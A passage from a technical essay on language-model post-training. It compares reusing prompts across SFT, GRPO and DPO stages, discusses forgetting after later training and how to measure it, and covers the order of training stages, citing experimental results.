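With full overlap, GRPO added practically nothing to SFT. Partial overlap reduced the gain much less. On Gaokao, the run with 70 per cent fresh prompts achieved 73 per cent of the fresh-only run's gain in faithful translations, about what one would expect if the reused prompts neither helped nor hurt. On Putnam, it achieved 92 per cent.

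Su and colleagues did only one training run per condition, on one model and one task, so the small gap between 0 and 30 per cent may be chance. The gap between 0 and 100 per cent is much less likely to be. They also used Gemini both to provide the reward and to score the test, and nobody checked its scores against human opinion. But the compilation results, which don't depend on Gemini, follow the same pattern.

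A bigger limitation for a developer is that the model trained on about 36,000 different problems over the two stages with no overlap, but only 20,000 with full overlap. Su and colleagues mention this greater variety as a simpler explanation for their result. They describe separating the two sets as free. It requires no extra computing, but each GRPO prompt came with a correct translation for Gemini to consult, so the run without overlap used 16,000 more labelled problems. A developer who has only 20,000 would have to take prompts away from SFT to keep some fresh for GRPO, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is worthwhile.

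### A case where full overlap worked

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, used the same 46,000 mathematics problems for both stages. Their aim was to compare two-stage training with methods that blend the stages, but their results also show that GRPO can work well when it reuses all the prompts from SFT.

Limozin and colleagues ran SFT for three passes over solutions written by DeepSeek R1, then ran GRPO for 500 steps on the same problems, checking the model's answers against the known ones. The average score of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.2 after SFT to 57.0 after GRPO. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.9 to 43.7 on five benchmarks. The Qwen model also improved from 52.4 to 59.9 on science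 and general knowledge tests outside its training data.

So full overlap doesn't always make GRPO redundant. But Limozin and colleagues didn't also run GRPO on fresh problems, which might have raised the scores further.

### When all the answers score alike

Reuse is useless in one case and productive in the other, most likely because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, and SFT can cause this.

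In the version of GRPO that Ettinger and colleagues use, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the model has learned a Lean translation so thoroughly that four attempts all score 0.9, every advantage is zero. On an unfamiliar statement, the attempts might score 0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.35. The second attempt then has an advantage of +0.55 and the two failures have −0.35 each, so the model has something to learn from.

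In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, the models could still improve on the problems after SFT. At the start of GRPO, the Qwen model earned a little over 80 per cent of the possible reward on its training problems and the Llama model about 60 per cent. If every problem had the same chance of success, 83 per cent of Qwen's groups of eight answers and 98 per cent of Llama's would contain both right and wrong answers. The true percentages must be lower because some problems are much easier than others, but plenty of groups probably had mixed results. The demonstrations averaged about 4,200 tokens, and a solution that long is harder to memorize than a Lean statement of a few lines. This may be why three epochs of SFT left more to learn here than two epochs did in the Lean experiment.

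Neither team tested this hypothesis directly. Su and colleagues propose a similar explanation, which they call reward saturation, and point out that the runs with more overlap had lower entropy. However, the run with 30 per cent overlap earned the highest average reward during training, higher than the run with full overlap. This fits the explanation badly, because another run could hardly have beaten full overlap if full overlap had produced almost perfect scores. The model may have kept giving nearly the same partly memorized translation, mistakes included, so that its scores were similar without being high. Or the number of different problems may have mattered more than saturation did.

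A developer who uses GRPO can filter prompts by the model's current success rate without deciding whether to reuse SFT prompts. Before RLVR on their 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the checkpoint they were about to train. They removed every prompt with a success rate above 62.5 per cent, meaning six or more correct answers. This kind of filter removes prompts the model learned to answer during SFT, as well as new prompts that are too easy.

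### Why DPO may behave differently

DPO doesn't depend on variety in the model's own answers. Every stored pair starts with the same weight of 0.5 (before scaling by $\beta$), regardless of how well the model has learned the prompt.

Reuse could still change what DPO learns. Suppose the chosen response is a 100-token demonstration and SFT has raised the probability of each token to 0.95. The response's log-probability is then 100 × log 0.95, or about −5.1. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, the log-ratio of the chosen response can rise by at most 5.1. In the earlier DPO example, lowering the loss to 0.1 required a gap of about 22.5 between the log-ratios. Here at least 17.4 of that would have to come from making the rejected response less likely. An unfamiliar response with token probabilities around 0.6 has a log-probability of about −51, which leaves ample room to raise it.

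On this reasoning, a comparison that repeats a demonstration mostly teaches the model what to avoid. That can be useful when the rejected response contains one specific mistake. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues turned nearly 20,000 instruction-following demonstrations into comparisons. They had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one constraint, such as a limit on length. The response to the rewritten prompt then broke the original constraint, so it could serve as the rejected response. These pairs significantly improved the IFEval score and barely reduced the average over all tests.

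If the developer reuses only the prompt and collects two new responses, the model has memorized neither, so this limit largely disappears. That would fit the small difference between used and unused prompts in Tülu 3, although Lambert and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

### SFT on the chosen responses

A developer can also take the demonstrations from the comparisons by running SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO on the full pairs, as Banerjee and colleagues did. OpenAI recommends this in the guide to its DPO fine-tuning service, which it is now winding down. It advises developers to use all or some of the preferred responses for SFT and to make sure they are good quality and represent the task well.

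The main advantage of also using comparisons for SFT is that the developer avoids a cold start without paying extra for demonstrations. Suppose demonstrations cost \$1.00 each and comparisons cost \$0.67. A developer who spends \$250 on demonstrations and \$750 on comparisons gets 250 demonstrations and 1,119 comparisons. Spending the full \$1,000 on comparisons buys 1,492, and each also provides an SFT example.

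Those 1,492 examples may be worse than purpose-written ones, because some chosen responses are only the better of two poor ones, and SFT would teach the model to imitate them. The developer can easily leave such responses out if the dataset has absolute ratings, as HelpSteer does. Without ratings, the developer could ask annotators to mark which chosen responses are good enough to imitate, which takes less time than writing new ones.

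The two stages can use different pairs. A developer with 1,492 comparisons could run SFT on the 500 best chosen responses and DPO on all of the comparisons. The model would then have already trained on the prompts and chosen responses in about a third of the DPO pairs, and the rest would be new to it.

Reusing prompts makes most sense when the data comes from people with rare knowledge. In the study of Islamic ethics, theology and law, separate prompts would have required giving up some of the experts' demonstrations or having the experts find more questions.

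For everyday requests, by contrast, prompts are plentiful. An annotator takes about as long to judge two answers to a new prompt as to a reused one, so a developer may as well use new prompts.

### One set of prompts for the reward model and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, a developer who uses a trained reward model needs prompts for the comparisons that train it and again for reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues used the same prompts for both when they compared PPO with DPO. PPO performed slightly worse on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one machine. They reused the prompts to make the comparison fair and didn't try PPO on new ones, so it isn't clear whether reuse hurt PPO's performance.

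Reusing the reward model's prompts for reinforcement learning can be risky, because the reward model can memorize accidents of its training data, including mistaken labels, and reinforcement learning on the same prompts may exploit them. Fresh prompts are also cheap at this stage because, as with InstructGPT, nobody has to label them. A sensible default is to use mostly fresh prompts and to keep some labelled comparisons out of the reward model's training to check how well it predicts human choices.

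Olmo 3 reuses SFT data in reinforcement learning in another way. Ettinger and colleagues took general chat prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them for clarity, and extracted reference answers from the original demonstrations. They removed prompts on which another model's answers matched the reference almost completely or hardly at all, since those were likely to be too easy, too hard or badly written. During reinforcement learning, a language model compared each new answer with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1.

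The same approach could get more use out of a small set of human demonstrations, because an expert's answer would serve first as an example to imitate and later as a reference for grading. It would also risk saturation, since SFT would already have taught the model to produce answers close to the reference.

### Separating prompts and testing overlap

Before testing overlap, a developer has to know which prompts are really the same. Su and colleagues removed duplicates with SHA-256, a function that turns each text into a short code. The codes match only if the texts are identical, so a problem with one changed word would count as new. Public datasets also overlap with one another. In one of the four sources Su and colleagues used, 15 to 20 per cent of the content came from two of the others.

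The following procedure is a suggestion based on these experiments.

1. Remove exact duplicates after making spacing, punctuation and capital letters uniform.
2. Find near-duplicates and put them into groups. Ettinger and colleagues remove training data that shares at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, and the same method can compare SFT prompts with preference prompts. To catch paraphrases, convert the prompts to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and look for very similar ones. The Ling Team removed the most similar 10 to 20 per cent of its synthetic SFT data in this way without harming the model's core abilities.
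3. Set aside the test prompts before assigning any others. Move whole groups, so that no test prompt has a near-copy in training.
4. Divide the remaining groups into set A, for SFT, and set B, which SFT never uses.
5. Train one SFT model on set A. From that checkpoint, run the second stage three times with equal numbers of prompts, taking them all from A, half from each set, or all from B. Use the same method to produce and judge the responses each time.
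6. Repeat each run with at least three seeds. Record results for reused and fresh prompts separately. With GRPO, count the groups in which all rewards are equal. With DPO, track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

With 3,000 prompts in each set, the test needs 6,000 comparisons, because the half-and-half run can reuse comparisons from the other two. These would cost \$4,020 at \$0.67 each, or about \$7 at the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for synthetic ones. Most developers would have to start with synthetic judgments and accept that human judgments might lead to a different result.

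This test applies to a developer who can get more prompts. For a developer with only 3,000, the relevant comparison is between using all of them in both stages and using a different 1,500 in each. The first option requires twice as many annotations, so the comparison should include the extra cost.

For GRPO, one more run can help show whether fresh prompts work better because reused prompts are saturated or because fresh prompts add variety. The developer selects reused prompts on which the SFT model gives both good and bad answers, then selects fresh prompts with the same range of success rates. If the two sets now work equally well, saturation was probably the main problem. If the fresh prompts still work better, variety probably matters apart from saturation.

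Small effects will be hard to detect. On 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than the change in the average from the WildChat prompts in Tülu 3. If changing the arrangement affects the results no more than changing the seed does, the developer can choose the cheaper arrangement.

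## What later training makes a model forget, and how to measure it

Each stage of training changes the same network, so preference training can undo what the model learned from demonstrations. When the damage is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, a term from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines it as a much higher loss after fine-tuning than before on material unlike the new training data. The classic remedy is replay, mixing some of the earlier training data into the new.

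In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on specialist subjects reduced models' general ability by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Qwen 3 8B acknowledged non-food queries 99.6 per cent of the time before training on nutrition data and 10.7 per cent afterwards.

A developer with two training stages can lose three different things:

- **Pretrained ability**, such as factual knowledge or a command of other languages.
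- **What SFT taught**, such as keeping to two sentences when the user asks for two.
- **Earlier preferences**, if the developer trains on comparisons in more than one round.

Most experiments measure general ability in a released chat model, which mixes pretrained ability with whatever the model's makers taught it later. For dividing a budget, the loss of what SFT taught matters most, because it determines whether money spent on demonstrations still has an effect after the preference stage. There is less direct evidence about this loss than about the others.

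### SFT and GRPO at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and they kept only solutions with the right final answer. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

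A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one SFT run with one GRPO run would not show which method forgets more. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old ones. At the same score on the new task, GRPO left scores on the old tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when the researchers tested it on opening and closing drawers.

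Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A developer can calculate this without data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a pretrained model can do.

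The strongest evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from a toy experiment. A small network learned to recognize clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and was then trained further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes ($R^2$ = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

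The toy task also made it possible to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the answers it trains on. Suppose that, given a 4, the network assigns probabilities of 5 per cent to the label 0, 15 per cent to 2, 30 per cent to 4, and a combined 50 per cent to the odd labels. Demonstrations that label every even digit 0 push all the probability onto an answer the network rarely gave. Demonstrations that use the labels 0, 2 and 4 in the proportions 10, 30 and 60 per cent are just as correct, but they preserve the relative probabilities the network already gave the right answers. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions, averaged over the new one, is log 20 (about 3.0) for the first set and log 2 (about 0.69) for the second.

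Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest correct distribution for every image and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The distribution of training answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm, at least in a small image classifier. There is no practical way to calculate that distribution for open-ended text.

Training on correct demonstrations can still make a model forget what it learned earlier if their style is unfamiliar. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier, in which fitting the style of new examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on old ones.

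### On-policy data or negative examples?

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the result. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested each difference separately on the chemistry task.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
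| Stored answers | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on the current model's answers reduced forgetting, and adding wrong answers made little difference.

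By this reasoning, DPO should cause about as much forgetting as SFT because, although it uses negative examples, it trains on stored answers. SimPO is a poor stand-in for DPO, though, because nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point. Both answers in each pair also came from outside models, whereas developers often build DPO pairs from their own SFT model's answers.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also concluded that on-policy data was responsible. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives results in percentage points for the larger models. "Loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

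| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

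After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 per cent to zero.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model must have written the answers it trains on. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the starting model had written all the correct answers before training. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and scored at least as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT. DPO pairs sampled once from the SFT model resemble the answers written before training, although DPO has a reference model to limit forgetting.

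### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimizes the forward KL, which averages over the answers an ideal model would give, so it penalizes a model for missing any of them. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers and penalizes those the ideal model would rarely give.

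Suppose an ideal model gives each of two good answers 49 per cent of the time and a bad answer 2 per cent of the time. Here are two imperfect models:

| Model | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spreads evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the second model, even though it gives the bad answer a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the first, which has almost stopped giving one of the good answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT, but it caused less.

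Chen and colleagues reconcile the two with a simulation. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves for a model to cover. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave one to reach the other, and reverse KL did lose slightly more of the overlap with the old curve than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is complete overlap). They then gave the model two curves, with one already covering the old knowledge. Reverse KL moved the other curve to the new task and left the first largely alone. Forward KL drew probability away from the old knowledge and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model can behave differently in different contexts, so the two-curve version is probably more realistic.

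The simulation makes the result easier to understand but doesn't prove the explanation. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from the model's starting point. The mathematical link between reinforcement learning and reverse KL requires a KL penalty, but removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here (a correlation of 0.52) than in *RL's Razor*. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, SFT on outside answers produced a higher KL divergence than SFT on the model's own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (a loss of 28.9 points against 34.6). A rising KL divergence is a reason to test a model for forgetting, but it can't replace the test.

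### Gentler supervised training

Much of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from how researchers tune it. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) varied the learning rate and batch size in settings where earlier work had reported severe forgetting. On a tool-use task, a gentler SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on the old ones. In the MMLU experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had found their worst forgetting, another SFT setting matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

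The chemistry results conflict with *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach high accuracy on this task through SFT only with substantial forgetting. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 to forgetting. Choosing the settings by chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1. The lowest SFT learning rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried was 0.00001, so they may have missed settings that cause less forgetting.

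On-policy training still had an advantage on the hardest task, questions from the American bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own attempts, guided by a copy of the model that is given the demonstration. SFT gained 23.3 points on the task and lost 9.9 to forgetting, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When they allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. On-policy methods seem to be less sensitive to poorly chosen settings and sometimes offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, but training on demonstrations doesn't inevitably damage a model.

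Evidence from released models also suggests that severe forgetting is avoidable. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and factual knowledge, and improved mathematics. SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning had such similar effects that the team didn't separate them. The study shows what happens when experienced teams train models for general use, but it can't isolate the effect of any one method because the models differ in data, size and training method.

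Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues saw coding models refuse to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss on tests that require the model to write something, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable.

### DPO under matched conditions

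DPO runs usually have lower learning rates than SFT runs, and that alone could make DPO appear to cause less forgetting. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *CapTrack*. They trained seven chat models, from 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. The tests covered what a model can do, how it behaves by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats.

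In the main experiments, the researchers chose learning rates that gave SFT and DPO similar performance in the specialist field. DPO lowered general scores by an average of 2.43 per cent. In a controlled comparison, both methods used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. DPO lowered general scores by 2.71 per cent and SFT by 12.66 per cent. Equal learning rates don't guarantee equal learning, but DPO caused little forgetting in both comparisons.

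This is better evidence about DPO than the SimPO experiment is, and it suggests that training on stored comparisons can be fairly safe when a reference model is present. However, the DPO settings include a weight of 0.2 for RPO, a variant that usually adds slight imitation of the chosen response. The average also counts changes that some developers would welcome. For example, after SFT on legal data, the verbosity score fell by 39.3 per cent for Gemma models and 35.8 per cent for Llama models. Other changes were plainly harmful, such as a fall of up to 29.4 per cent in the Llama models' multilingual scores.

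Running DPO after SFT reversed some of the forgetting. The Llama models' instruction-following score was 13.5 per cent below its original level after SFT on legal data, but only 1.7 per cent below it after DPO. A developer who measures forgetting only at the end of SFT may therefore overestimate the final loss. The experiment doesn't show how much each preference example contributed to the recovery.

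At least one team has acted on this difference by leaving out a standalone SFT stage. *Thomson* (2026) reports that SFT quickly degraded general ability, even when the data was broad and included replay. The team instead uses DPO before reinforcement learning and adds some supervised training to the DPO objective where a task needs it.

### When a second round of preferences follows the first

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, 2026) tested whether training on new comparisons erases what a model learned from older ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, using four pairs of objectives in both orders. Their accuracy score is the share of held-out response pairs in which the trained model favors the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50 per cent means no overall change.

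| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on first objective, after round 1 | Accuracy on first objective, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
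| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The model mostly kept the preferences it had learned strongly, but weaker ones lost up to two thirds of their accuracy gain over 50 per cent. In UltraFeedback, the second round even improved accuracy on the first objective. This is less surprising given that training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3 per cent. A language model rated the answers for both instruction following and honesty, and its ratings may largely reflect one general impression of quality.

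HH-RLHF is the most relevant dataset for a developer buying human comparisons because people made the choices in it. Helpfulness and harmlessness each weakened when the model was later trained on the other. Although helpfulness weakened on average after harmlessness training, 39.3 per cent of the helpfulness pairs improved. The largest losses were among pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

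Direct conflict between the objectives doesn't seem to be the cause, because updates for the second objective were almost at right angles to those for the first and so didn't simply reverse what the model had learned. The model may have drifted because it no longer saw the earlier comparisons, which would be an argument for replay, but Bhandari and colleagues didn't test that. They also used LoRA and a single random seed, and they scored stored responses rather than new ones from the model.

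### Remedies and their data cost

The least demanding remedy is a lower learning rate, which needs no extra data apart from a test of old abilities. Joshi and colleagues tried only four settings and matched the best of 21 on two of their three tasks. They started with the smallest batch size, lowered the learning rate when scores on the old abilities had fallen by more than 2 points, and raised it otherwise.

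A KL penalty or, in DPO, a higher $\beta$ also requires no annotation, but holding a model near its starting point can prevent it from learning. Thede and colleagues found this trade-off with two other ways of limiting change, LoRA and averaging the trained weights with the original ones. Both reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain in legal performance.

Replay needs no new annotation if the developer still has the earlier data. Developers normally still have the SFT demonstrations, but they rarely have the pretraining text if the model came from another company. OpenAI had the pretraining text for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on it into reinforcement learning. This reduced the drops in standard benchmark scores and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

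Developers without the original data often use general instruction data as a substitute, with mixed results. Half of the SFT examples in *CapTrack* were general, yet SFT still caused considerable forgetting. Removing the general examples helped some abilities and hurt others. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), half of the preference data was general replay, and the DPO stage accounted for only about a ninth of the total fall in general ability. But the paper did not include a DPO run without replay, so the small loss may be due more to DPO itself than to the replay.

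Replaying demonstrations during DPO is a simple form of joint training. Fernando and colleagues proved that training on demonstrations and preference data in sequence can lead to a worse trade-off between the two than training on them jointly.

On-policy responses are expensive when people have to judge them. In the \$10,000 example, the developer spent \$7,500 on 11,190 comparisons, and judging fresh answers for a second epoch would cost another \$7,500. A more affordable plan is to buy half the comparisons, train on them, and sample new answers from the updated model for the other half. This keeps the total at 11,190 comparisons, but none of these studies tested the plan with human annotators.

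### A measuring procedure

The following procedure combines the methods of these studies.

1. Before training, set aside demonstrations from the SFT data and comparisons from the preference data. If there was an earlier preference round, set aside comparisons from that too.
2. Choose a few tests of general ability, including some in which the model has to write its answer. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories of test, but just three benchmarks (MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and the safety test WildGuardTest) led them to the same settings on two further tasks.
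3. Save the model that begins the stage and use it as the fixed point of comparison for every checkpoint.
4. At each checkpoint, record the SFT loss on the held-out demonstrations, the DPO loss on the held-out comparisons, and scores for the behaviour that each stage is supposed to teach.
5. Record the KL divergence from the starting model on prompts from the current stage.
6. Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, then choose the checkpoint with the largest gain within that limit.

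To estimate the KL divergence, sample one answer $y_i$ from the starting model for each of $n$ prompts and calculate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

If the answers have an average log-probability of −40 under the starting model and −46 under the checkpoint, the estimate is 6. The developer can generate the answers once and reuse them for every checkpoint.

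It also helps to keep the result for each question. A model can forget 50 facts and learn 50 others without any change in its average. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtract an estimate of how many would change through lucky guessing. With $k$ options per question and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, they subtract

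$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

This correction can be too small. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after training, and 90 answers change from right to wrong. The formula counts 30 of those changes as chance and 60 as forgetting. But a model with this accuracy can reliably answer about 600 questions and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of them right. If it guesses afresh on the same 400 questions, 75 of those 100 correct guesses will become wrong even though the model has forgotten nothing. A safer baseline is the number of answers that change when the starting model is tested twice with different random seeds.

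When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness and then for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. A few pairs with very large margins can raise the average while many others get worse, so the log should include both measures for preference data.

### Reading the log

The invented log below covers one epoch of DPO on 11,190 comparisons. Before DPO, SFT on 2,500 demonstrations taught the model to obey length limits, among other things. Preference accuracy is relative to the starting model, as in the study by Bhandari and colleagues.

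| DPO updates | SFT loss per token | DPO loss | Preference accuracy | Length limits obeyed | General knowledge | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 50% | 91% | 62% | 0 |
| 175 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 64% | 92% | 62% | 2 |
| 350 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 69% | 90% | 62% | 5 |
| 525 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 71% | 78% | 61% | 14 |
| 700 | 1.58 | 0.56 | 72% | 66% | 60% | 27 |

By the last checkpoint, the model ignores a third of the length limits, but a developer who looked only at the preference data would still choose it. The model's general knowledge has barely changed, so it has mainly lost something it learned in SFT. A standard multiple-choice benchmark would have missed this loss.

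The rise in SFT loss between updates 0 and 350 does not by itself show forgetting, because DPO can make the annotators' exact words less likely without making the model any worse at obeying the limits. With 500 test prompts, the change from 91 to 90 per cent is well within the margin of error. The fall to 78 per cent is outside that margin and coincides with a jump in KL divergence.

The checkpoint at 350 updates is the sensible choice. Training until 525 would raise preference accuracy by 2 points but lower the score on length limits by 12. Before buying more demonstrations, the developer should read some of the comparisons. If annotators often chose answers that broke the limits, the next round of DPO would undo what the extra demonstrations taught. It would be cheaper to correct those comparisons, or to replay some of the 2,500 demonstrations the developer already owns.

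## Which stage should come first

In that example, DPO ran second and undid something SFT had taught, so a developer might consider putting the demonstrations last. Controlled experiments on order favor training on demonstrations first, but nearly all of them used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. For human preferences, developers have to rely mostly on what experienced teams chose to do.

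### What the second stage inherits

The second stage starts from the weights the first one produced, so a small difference after the first stage can grow during the second. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 0.00002 to 0.000005 for a Llama 3 model and 0.000001 for a Mistral model, then ran DPO with the same settings as before. The SFT models improved moderately, and the DPO models improved much more. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar effect on UltraFeedback. Ordinary SFT seemed to overfit a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and left DPO less able to improve it, while a version of SFT that limits how much the model changes avoided the problem.

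DPO also takes its reference model from the first stage. In experiments on security flaws, *From SFT to RL* compared DPO with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. ORPO did better after one epoch of SFT, but DPO gained more from further SFT and eventually overtook it. DPO may therefore depend more on SFT than ORPO does, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

In on-policy training, the first stage also shapes the data for the second, because the model generates that data itself. A model that has learned to solve problems in numbered steps will mostly sample answers in numbered steps, and training can only reward answers that the model samples.

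DPO's reference model discourages drift from the SFT model, but the ordinary SFT loss has no term that preserves the effects of earlier preference training. SFT also pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, and reinforcement learning tends to leave a model with most of its probability on one next token. If such a model gives the demonstrator's token a probability of 1 per cent, the loss on that token is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a less certain model that gives it 20 per cent.

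### Reinforcement learning before and after SFT

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both orders of SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) in *SRFT*, while developing a method that merges the two stages. They trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek R1. They ran SFT for three passes over the solutions. For RL, they used GRPO for 500 steps, with eight answers per problem and a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

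| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 64.8 | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 21.2 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| RL only | 21.2 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.5 | 86.4 | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 10.5 | 73.6 | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 13.1 | 70.2 | 38.3 |

SFT after RL erased 12 of the 15 points the model had gained. The result was 10 points worse than SFT on the untrained model. On AIME 2024, the model finished below its starting score.

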